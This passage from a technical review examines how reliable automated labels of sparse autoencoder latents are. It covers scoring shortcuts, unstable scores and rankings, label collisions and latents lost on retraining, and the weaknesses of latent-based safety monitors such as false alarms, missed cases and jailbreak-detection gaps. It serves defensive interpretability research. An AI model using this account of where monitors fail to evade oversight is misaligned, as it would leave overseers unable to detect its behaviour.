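A simulator can also outscore GPT-4 on OpenAI's neuron data by knowing which excerpts are active, without knowing which tokens the neuron fires on. The data mixes excerpts that strongly activate a neuron with random ones, and lists the five strongest first. Over 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout the first five excerpts and nowhere else reached an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it can't have used this cue.

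### Whether scorers exploit the cues

If the scorers had relied fully on the ninth-token shortcut, they should have scored close to 0.979, and they didn't. Chen looked for items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer and found only 16 for each of three scorers. In 11 of these, the latent fired but the ninth token wasn't marked, and the scorers correctly answered yes on 9, 9 and 10 of them. In the other five, the ninth token was marked but the latent didn't fire, and all three scorers correctly answered no. These items show no sign that the scorers used the shortcut, but 16 are too few to rule it out.

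It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks. They tended to do better on latents for which the counting rule also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but this may be because latents that fire on a single token are easier for both.

Chen then tested scorers on excerpts from ordinary web text, with the strongest activation at a random place in the window to remove the position cue. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its simulation score averaged 0.331 over 49 latents with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between latents. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Explanation scores can therefore measure something about the label when the test items don't contain such cues.

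Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's own excerpts, averaging 0.478 for the same latents. Part of this difference may come from the length and mix of the excerpts, which also changed. The latents ranked similarly on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so Chen did not show that the cue changes which latents look best. The problem is mainly with how high the scores are. A fuzzing score of 0.84 is little evidence for a label on items where a rule that ignores the label scores 0.97. It would be much more informative next to the same scorer's result with a label from another latent.

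The risk is greater for scorers trained on such items. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens a latent fires on. A copy trained without labels scored 83% as high as the full model on new latents. The full model's score fell by 63% on ordinary web text.

### Repeating the test

Someone who relies on one latent also needs its score to be repeatable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They drew different activating excerpts from the same corpus, used another corpus, switched the explainer from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o mini, or reworded the label without changing its meaning. They tested Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger open model, with a target of about 250 latents per experiment.

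They measured repeatability with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of all variation in the scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same latent. Suppose latents' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. If repeated scores of one latent also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead, the ICC is 0.2. By the convention that van der Ben and colleagues follow, ICCs below 0.5 are poor and ICCs of at least 0.75 are good. An estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when the scores show no lasting differences between latents.

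Each cell in the table gives the value for Pythia, then the one for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating excerpts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

All six values are poor, but the first row is the most worrying because nobody has a reason to prefer one random draw of excerpts over another. Small tests probably contribute to the poor values. If a scorer has a true accuracy of 85% on a latent, its measured accuracy on 20 excerpts has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, which can easily exceed the real differences between latents.

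A low value in the second row is less clearly a fault, because a latent for computer code may deserve a high score on code and a low one on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, two broad collections where specialised latents should matter less.

Detection and simulation scores stayed fairly stable when only the wording of the label changed, but fuzzing scores did not. A correct label may therefore score low on fuzzing because of its phrasing, which may have happened to some of the experts' careful labels in the audit by Parkhamchuk and Payne. Reading the labels doesn't reveal which scores are unstable, because labels from different runs remained similar in meaning even when their scores differed widely.

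A low ICC shows that the scores don't reliably distinguish these latents, but not how far a single score is from the truth. If all latents in a dictionary had equally good labels, the ICC would be close to zero even if every score were accurate to within a point, because there would be no lasting differences to detect. The experiments were also limited to one layer in each model and one scorer.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

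These problems are easy to miss because the average score hardly changes. Across four corpora, the average detection score for the Pythia latents stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But when van der Ben and colleagues ranked latents by simulation or detection score, the top ten from one draw of excerpts overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random lists would.

The average score can be reproducible even when the ranking of latents is not, because random errors cancel in an average but not in a ranking. Suppose 250 latents all have a true score of 0.7 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the 250 scores has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{250}$, or about 0.006, so two runs will give nearly the same average. The ten highest scores will mostly be around 0.9, but only because those latents had the largest positive errors. On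 average, the top ten from a second run will share $10 \times 10/250 = 0.4$ latents with the first.

This effect applies to anyone who picks the best-scoring latents for a monitor or an experiment. The chosen latents' scores will also tend to fall on a new test, because the selection favoured latents whose errors happened to raise their scores. Researchers who compare whole SAEs benefit from the stable averages, but Van der Ben and colleagues found that the choices in the labelling and scoring procedure together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, for every metric and in both models. The design contributed at most 11%. A difference in average scores between two papers may therefore come from the corpora or excerpts they used.

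Averaging several draws makes the score of a single latent more reliable. If one draw has an ICC of $\rho$, the average of $n$ draws has

$$\mathrm{ICC}_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Detection scores on Pythia, where $\rho$ is 0.18, take 14 draws to reach 0.75. On Apertus, where $\rho$ is 0.07, they take 40. At the price Paulo and colleagues gave for a detection test with 100 excerpts, 14 tests cost about 8 cents per latent, which is a lot for a dictionary of millions of latents but very little for a single latent that someone plans to depend on. Averaging removes only random error, so it would not help with a cue like the one Chen found, which is present in every draw.

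### Scoring the latent without a label

Some of this instability comes from the label itself, since the explainer and its wording both affect the score. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests latents without labels. In its *intruder detection* test, a person or language model reads five excerpts, four of which activate the latent, and tries to pick the one that does not. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the test covers every tenth, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

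Paulo and Belrose tried the intruder test on 56 latents from SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a very small open model. They took the test themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time among the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the human testers did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, though it usually found fewer intruders. A version that uses less compute, comparing excerpts with a small embedding model, agreed much less with the human testers, with a correlation of 0.48.

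The intruder test helps show whether a low explanation score is due to the label or the latent, which was hard to determine from the audits of labels. If people can reliably find the intruder, the latent's excerpts have something in common, and the label is probably the cause of a low score. If they can't, a better explainer is unlikely to help.

In a variant of the test, all five excerpts activate the latent, but one comes from a different tenth of the latent's activation range. If strong and weak activations meant the same thing, a model could only guess which excerpt was the odd one out. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four excerpts came from the top tenth and one from the bottom. The weakest activations of many latents therefore look different from the strongest, which supports the earlier warning about labels written from the strongest excerpts alone. The main test compares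 only excerpts of similar strength, so a latent that means one thing when it fires strongly and another when it fires weakly could pass at every level.

A test without the label still has the other problems in this section. The result depends on the sample of excerpts. If a latent's true rate is 65%, the measured rate has a standard error of 15 percentage points with 10 trials and 7 with 50. The activating excerpts have marks on the tokens where the latent fires, while the intruder has marks on random tokens. A reader might spot the intruder because its marks look haphazard, a shortcut much like those in fuzzing. Paulo and Belrose gave the intruder about as many marks as the others, which should at least prevent readers from identifying it by counting marks.

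Intruder detection also can't show that a label is correct, because it doesn't use the label. In one of the random models that Heap and colleagues studied, a latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Anyone shown those excerpts could pick out an intruder that lacks the word. The latent would therefore probably score very well, even though its automatic label describes nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

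## Many latents under one label, and labels that do not survive a retrained model

Claim 6 is that the label picks out one latent and stays true after the model or the SAE changes. This can fail through a *collision*, in which several latents have the same label, so the label doesn't identify any one of them even if it is true of each. It can also fail after retraining, when a concept that used to have its own latent may be represented by a different latent, by several, or by none, so a stored latent number no longer refers to that concept. Both failures are distinct from polysemanticity because they can occur even when every latent has a single clear meaning.

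### How far a label narrows the search

In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann counted how often labels repeated among 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia 70M. Researchers had labelled these latents by hand for an earlier project. The latents had 235 distinct labels between them, and 82% had the same label as at least one other latent. 101 of them were labelled "plural nouns".

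McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. Finding one latent among $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each one halves the candidates. If $n_a$ latents share the label $a$, someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits. The average over all latents is

$$H(\text{latent} \mid \text{label}) = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a.$$

If three of four latents are labelled "plural nouns" and the fourth is labelled "she", identifying one of them takes 2 bits without the labels and an average of $0.75 \times \log_2 3 = 1.19$ bits with them. For the 722 latents, it takes 9.50 bits without the labels and an average of 2.85 with them, which is equivalent to choosing among $2^{2.85}$, or about seven, equally likely candidates. The remaining uncertainty varies widely across latents, since 18% of them have a unique label. The label "plural nouns" accounts for about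 a third of the 2.85 bits.

This figure overstates the problem for someone who knows which SAE they are using, because it pools two models, many layers and several components within each layer. Knowing the model helps little, since McCann's results for each model imply an average of about 2.7 bits. Knowing the layer and component should help more. The 101 "plural nouns" latents come from 18 combinations of layer and component, an average of 5.6 in each. But some collisions remain, since all ten latents labelled "she" come from the same layer and component, as do all nine labelled "he".

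The sample is also unusual because nearly all of its most common labels concern grammatical number or gender. A random sample of 722 latents would probably have fewer collisions, but a complete dictionary has many more latents that could share a label.

McCann expects machine-written labels to collide more than human ones, but did not measure this. The method counts only identical wording, so it treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels. The human labels averaged three words, while explainers often write a whole sentence, which is unlikely to recur word for word. Machine labels could therefore collide less on this measure even if readers found them just as hard to tell apart. A fair comparison would need to group labels by meaning.

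### Testing a label against similar latents

Detection scoring doesn't reveal a collision, because it tests only whether the label predicts when one latent fires. McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which tests whether the label also distinguishes that latent from similar ones.

The researchers' notes describe some "plural nouns" latents as active in algebra and others in scientific text. Suppose latent A fires on plural nouns in algebra and latent B on plural nouns in biology. The test pairs a text that activates only A, such as "the roots of both equations", with one that activates only B, such as "the cells of both embryos". A scorer reads A's label and estimates how likely A is to fire on each text. The order is right if the text that activates A gets the higher estimate. With the label "plural nouns", the scorer might estimate 0.90 for the algebra text and 0.91 for the biology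 text, so the order is down to chance. With "plural nouns in algebra", it might estimate 0.95 and 0.10. The discrimination score is the share of such pairs that the scorer puts in the right order, averaged over the latents whose firings overlap most with A's.

With eight similar latents and four pairs for each, the test needs 32 comparisons per label. McCann has not yet run it, and the formula needs a small correction because it counts a tie as a failure. A scorer that gave both texts 0.90 would get 0 instead of the 0.5 that McCann expects for an uninformative label.

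McCann's alternative takes less compute. It divides the detection score by the number of latents that share the label, so a "plural nouns" label that scored 0.95 would drop below 0.01. But rewording a label with a synonym avoids the penalty, and the result depends on how many other latents have been labeled.

Better-worded labels can't separate two latents that always fire together. Zhang and Wang treat such duplication as a fault of the dictionary, which should ideally have one latent per concept. They found that latents with the largest share of total activation were more likely to have near-copies, meaning other latents with almost the same decoder direction.

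### The same data with a different seed

A latent's number has no meaning outside its SAE. Shuffling the encoder rows and decoder columns in the same way produces an SAE that computes the same thing with its latents renumbered. A second training run will therefore number its latents differently even if it learns the same ones.

A retrained SAE often doesn't learn the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their *seed*, which sets the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize average similarity, first comparing encoder rows and then decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both comparisons, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared between two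 SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% between two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

A latent whose label scores well may have no counterpart in a second SAE. One latent's label, about abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 on detection. Its partner in the second SAE had a label about characters inside longer words, and the two latents had a similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, and latents that appeared in more SAEs had higher scores on average. Still, someone who built a tool on the first latent might find nothing to replace it in the second SAE.

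Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*, reporting that well-designed TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, reach a consistency of 0.80 between runs. But this is an average over matched latents, so many latents could still lack a close counterpart in the other run. If 60% of latents had a perfect match and the other 40% had partners with a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80.

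In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how reliably each latent reappears. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text still left about 8% unstable. An SAE with the standard sparsity penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

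Removing the unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many because they fire less often. The unstable latents' labels were also more often about spelling, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of the stable latents' labels. These results are reassuring for common concepts, but removing a latent for a rare safety concern could also have little effect on average predictions.

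Stability can also distinguish a trained model from a random one, which explanation scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across seeds.

When a latent has no counterpart in a retrained SAE, several of the new latents may still carry its information jointly. Unstable latents from different runs tend to lie in the same region of activation space, which each SAE divides differently. For example, one SAE might have a latent that points at equal angles to three perpendicular axes, while another has one latent along each axis. The first latent's cosine similarity with each of the other three is only 0.58, so it has no match at a threshold of 0.7, but the three together can represent its direction exactly. A monitor built on the first latent would have to combine all three latents in the second SAE.

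Operators may be able to identify unstable latents without training more SAEs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicted stability from six statistics of a single run with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 from firing frequency alone. But with 256 active latents per token, hardly any latents were stable.

Two latents with similar decoder directions may still fire on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested matched latents in image models by removing a latent and, separately, its match from an SAE trained with a different seed. A pair passed if the two effects on the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE width. Li could not tell whether latents that passed kept their names, because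 the available image annotations named too few latents.

### Why a wider SAE doesn't settle the matter

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that narrow SAEs were incomplete and that the latents of wide ones could often be divided further. They call a list of concepts *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided. If a language model had such a list, a large enough SAE might find it, and latents could then have permanent names.

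One way to test whether an SAE is complete is to add latents from a wider SAE to it, one at a time. If the reconstruction error falls, the narrower SAE lacked the added latent's information. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. An SAE on GPT-2 with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the most similar latents in an SAE half as wide had a similarity of only about 0.3. In total, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in the narrower SAE.

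Wider SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each, and a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. An operator who moved a "blue" monitor to the wider SAE would have to replace one latent with three.

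To see whether real latents are combinations like these, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so they missed much of what distinguishes the latents.

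The label "Einstein" can be accurate for its latent, but a narrower SAE may represent Einstein only as a combination of several latents. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the SAE width that suits the task. They studied two fairly small models and no very large SAEs.

### Keeping the SAE when the model changes

Training a new SAE after every model update takes a lot of compute, so operators have good reason to keep the old one. If they do, each latent number still refers to the same encoder row and decoder direction, but the updated model gives the encoder different activations.

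Early results suggested that SAEs often still work after a model is fine-tuned. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked nearly as well in the chat versions as new SAEs did. They did not transfer for the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in fine-tuning. *Gemma Scope* (2024) also found good transfer and suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes how much a model uses its old features, while adding a few for chat. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that transfer failed only at the deepest layer in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

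These tests measure how well the SAE rebuilds activations or preserves the model's predictions. A label depends on when its latent fires, which can change while reconstruction stays good. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that base SAEs reconstructed the activations of six chat models only about 7 to 9% worse. But on the 13 to 17% of tokens where the base and chat activations differed most, the latents active in both models made up only 10 to 50% of those active in either. With 100 active latents per token, this means the two models shared about 18 to 67.

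They also listed the 64 latents in Gemma 2 2B that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five appeared on both lists. A label written from the base model's excerpts may therefore not mention harmful requests, even if the latent responds to them in the chat model. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, which used a chat template for the chat model and a simpler format for the base model.

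Even a little fine-tuning can change which latents fire. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of logical inference and analyzed its activations with an SAE trained on the original model. In a late layer, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the latents had a similarity of only 0.56. For 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, the similarities were 0.98 and 0.71.

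A similarity of 0.96 means that the activation vector moved by at least 28% of its length. Latents in these SAEs fire only above a threshold, so a move of that size can switch many of them on or off. Random noise of the same size might do the same. The drop is therefore a reason to test the labels again, but it doesn't show that any of them has become false.

Compressing a model raises the same issue. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested old SAEs after removing half the weights of Gemma 3 1B. Pruning with a method called Wanda raised the unexplained variance from 1.1% to 2.4%, and the paper concludes that users of this method can keep their SAEs. Removing the smallest weights instead raised it to 7.7% and reduced the number of active latents per token from 11.4 to 4.5. An old label's sensitivity could fall sharply in that case.

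Researchers can also train one dictionary, called a *crosscoder*, on both versions of a model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses crosscoders to track how concepts change during fine-tuning. Each latent has the same number in both models, so researchers don't need to match latents, but they still have to check each label in both models.

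### Stored latent numbers after an update

What an operator needs to test again depends on what changed.

| What changed | What the stored number now refers to | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label's wording | The same latent | The new label |
| The model, with the old SAE kept | The same SAE weights, applied to new activations | Every claim that the use requires |
| The SAE, with or without the model | Usually an unrelated latent | Every claim, after finding a replacement latent |

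In production code, the third case can go unnoticed. If a monitor reads latent 4,312 and the new SAE also has a latent with that number, the software will run without an error but track something else. Storing an identifier for the exact model and SAE with the latent number lets the software stop when either changes.

An audit log entry needs the same identifiers, along with the layer and the label used at the time, so that a later auditor with the old weights can repeat the measurement. If the entry reads only "deception latent inactive", the auditor may not be able to tell which latent it refers to. The entry is evidence only about the old model, even if the new model uses the same SAE.

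When a model is updated but the old SAE is kept, the easiest way to check a label is to run the new model on the texts that originally established the label's precision and sensitivity. These texts should include inputs the update was meant to affect, such as harmful requests after safety training. Chopra's results suggest that even an update with 2,000 examples needs this check.

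## Labelled latents in runtime monitors and in safety audits

A runtime monitor checks every message a system handles, while a safety audit examines one model in depth, usually before release. A monitor that relied directly on a labelled latent would need claims 1, 2, 3 and 6 (precision, sensitivity, coverage and a lasting link between label and latent). An audit may also need claim 4, about the latent's effects. In the published cases, developers mostly don't rely on the label for these claims. They choose latents using labelled examples or causal measurements, then use the latents' labels to interpret what they found.

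### What rare events do to precision

Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, and 100 of them are real cases of what the operator is looking for. A latent fires on 80% of the real cases and on 1% of the other messages. It raises 80 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. In general, if a share $p$ of messages are real cases, the latent's sensitivity is $s$ and its false-alarm rate is $q$, then

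$$\text{precision} = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)q}.$$

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The table is generous because it keeps the sensitivity at 80% throughout, whereas raising the activation threshold would normally lower it.

The same latent would look excellent in an ordinary test. If half of the test messages were real cases, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would give a precision of 98.8%. Evidence for claim 1 from a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how often the alarms will be right in use.

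Research thresholds can be far too loose for this service. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains a safety classifier on SAE latents using 900 harmful and 900 benign prompts, and sets its threshold to allow false alarms on at most 5% of benign validation prompts. That limit is reasonable for an experiment, but here it would allow about 50,000 false alarms a day. A test on 900 benign prompts also could not confirm the rate the operator needs, because even one false alarm would be a rate of 0.11%, or about 1,100 a day.

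The rate also depends on which benign messages people send. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. If 1% of the service's messages were benign but sounded harmful, they alone would cause 2,900 to 4,200 false alarms a day. Those probes read raw activations, but latents can have the same problem. A latent that fires on any mention of explosives may have an accurate label and still be a poor detector of people who want to build a bomb.

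Whether a precision of 0.8% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the message or alerts a person, the monitor is useless. If it sends the message to a slower and more accurate check, that check has to process about 10,000 messages a day instead of a million. Sensitivity then matters more, because the second check never receives the 20 real cases that the latent missed.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

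The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses SAE latents to find personal data in messages to its AI agents, so that it can filter the data out before further processing. Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed the system with Rakuten and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire calls it the first known business use of SAEs to guard a language model.

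A copy of Llama 3.1 8B runs alongside the model that answers the user and processes each message. An SAE with 32,768 latents encodes the copy's activations at layer 12. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then uses the latents on each token to classify it as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The messages are in English and Japanese. To avoid training on customers' personal data, the developers trained the classifier only on synthetic messages. They tested it on real ones, which varied more in format and length and had a different mix of personal data.

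The main measure was recall (sensitivity), because missing personal data was the error Rakuten most wanted to avoid. On real messages, the classifier trained on latents had higher recall than any classifier trained on raw activations, including ones that could combine information across tokens. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the developers fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the latent classifier when a hit required the exact boundaries of a name or address, and better when finding half of the item was enough.

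Goodfire also compared the filter with *LLM judges*, which are language models prompted to find the personal data. At comparable accuracy, the filter cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1. (A shorter customer story from Goodfire gives the savings as 15 to 500 times instead of 10 to 500.) Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 51% as a judge, compared with 96% for the classifier that read its latents.

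All these figures come from a report written jointly by staff at the vendor and its customer, and outsiders can't repeat the test because Rakuten's messages are private. Some of the figures are also weak evidence for SAEs. A classifier on raw activations would be just as cheap, because most of the saving comes from using a small model. The jump from 51% to 96% shows that prompting was a poor way to use this small model, and the fine-tuned DeBERTa shows that a good filter doesn't need latents. The better recall on real messages after training on synthetic ones is the result that favours SAEs.

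The automated labels play almost no part in this filter. The random forest takes activation values as input, so shuffling the labels of all 32,768 latents would not change which tokens it flags. No single latent has to be precise or sensitive, because the forest can combine many weak ones. The filter needs a collective version of claim 3, that the latents together contain enough information about personal data in real messages. Goodfire suggests that readable latents can help developers check whether a classifier relies on sensible signals, and says that the ones used here were very interpretable, but it doesn't report the interpretability results.

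The design also avoids much of the trouble with claim 6. Because the filter has its own copy of Llama, Rakuten can update the model that answers users without changing the latents. But such a filter can only detect what is in the text. It never reads the answering model's activations, so it couldn't detect that the model was representing an intention to deceive.

### Latents against probes trained on examples

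Goodfire's result surprised its own researchers because most earlier comparisons had found the opposite. The best known is *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025 by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected a classifier that used only a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

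The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, wordings designed to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The test set used jailbreaks that were absent from training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as repeating the text in capitals.

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. About 20 latents together could fit the training data, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

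This is partly because the SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score dropped by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A small loss in an ordinary test therefore doesn't rule out a larger one in deployment. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or that the SAE may have failed to learn it. In either case, the dictionary has no latent for harmful intent as the operator defines it, so claim 3 fails.

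Even the linear probe might not be good enough for the service in the earlier example. An AUROC of 0.999 means a benign message outranks a real case once in 1,000 comparisons. With 999,900 benign messages a day, on average about 1,000 would rank above a given real case. That average may combine a few very hard cases with many easy ones, so the operator would need the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold, which the AUROC doesn't give.

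Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested many more tasks. They trained classifiers on the last token of each text in 113 datasets, on subjects from grammar to front-page headlines. The SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might, once with SAE classifiers among the options and once without. They then compared the two choices on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result was slightly worse than without the SAE option. Adding SAE classifiers also brought no average benefit when data were scarce or one class was rare. In separate tests with corrupted training labels and with altered prompts, SAE classifiers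 usually did worse than an ordinary probe.

How often SAE classifiers beat the alternatives depends heavily on how strong those alternatives are. When they used only the last token, SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, as Anthropic researchers had done in an earlier positive study, the share rose to 19.6% in a test on 60 datasets. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also read the whole text, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens.

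Two of their latents show how a label can mislead someone building a monitor. One, labelled "mentions of living rooms", identified English texts containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it doesn't fire on the French phrase, and the label doesn't indicate that the latent depends on the language. Another latent identified things connected with Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Searching the labels for Italy would have missed this latent, though it was easy to find using labelled examples.

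### Whether the comparison is fair to SAEs

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to Smith and colleagues' conclusion about SAEs. He expects that even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept, might not produce classifiers that work better on unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiment tests the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which can be false however good the SAE is. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for instance by removing those that look irrelevant to the task.

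Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of this. For three tasks on which SAE classifiers performed poorly on altered prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the eight most useful latents, and OpenAI's o1 model ranked the labels by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on the altered prompts by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for another. The third result is unclear, because the paper describes a gain of 0.077 from pruning but concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which would be consistent with a loss. The first two gains were small, and the living-room latent was still nearly useless in French. Its label was highly relevant to the task, so ranking by label could not have exposed the problem.

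A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that a probe learns the concept as the dataset's labellers define it, while an SAE may find a slightly different concept that the model itself uses. A better test of the SAE, the commenter argued, would be whether it can predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse. This is a good argument about what SAEs are for, but it doesn't help the operator of a monitor, who wants to detect harmful requests as people define them.

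Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where nobody can collect data that isolates the thing of interest. His example is a model that may be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks a person will accept, which look the same whenever the person is right. One reply questioned whether this problem would arise often, since a developer could put the effort spent on interpretability into collecting better data. The disagreement matters for labels because, without such data, the decision would have to rest on the label, and there would be no examples to test the label on.

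Later evidence is mixed. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report that classifiers on latents beat ordinary probes at detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. But they added up each latent's activations over the whole text, while the probes used only the last token, the same imbalance that had inflated the earlier results. Their classifiers also lost some accuracy when trained on English and tested on other languages.

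Restricting a probe to a few meaningful directions can help it generalise, even if SAE latents aren't the best directions to use. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) derived directions from a model's activations under harmful and harmless personas. Across ten datasets, probes that used only these directions generalised better than probes on the raw activations. This suggests that the hope behind the DeepMind experiment was not unreasonable.

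*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) questions how well both methods handle new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy case, the training data contain concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. Even an SAE given the correct values in training failed to reconstruct the missing pair, and linear probes can also fail when there are more concepts than dimensions. *Sparse coding*, which searches for the best latent values for each input instead of using one fixed encoder, recovered all three. This may well matter for monitors, because a disguised harmful request is often a new combination of familiar parts. However, the search takes more compute for each message.

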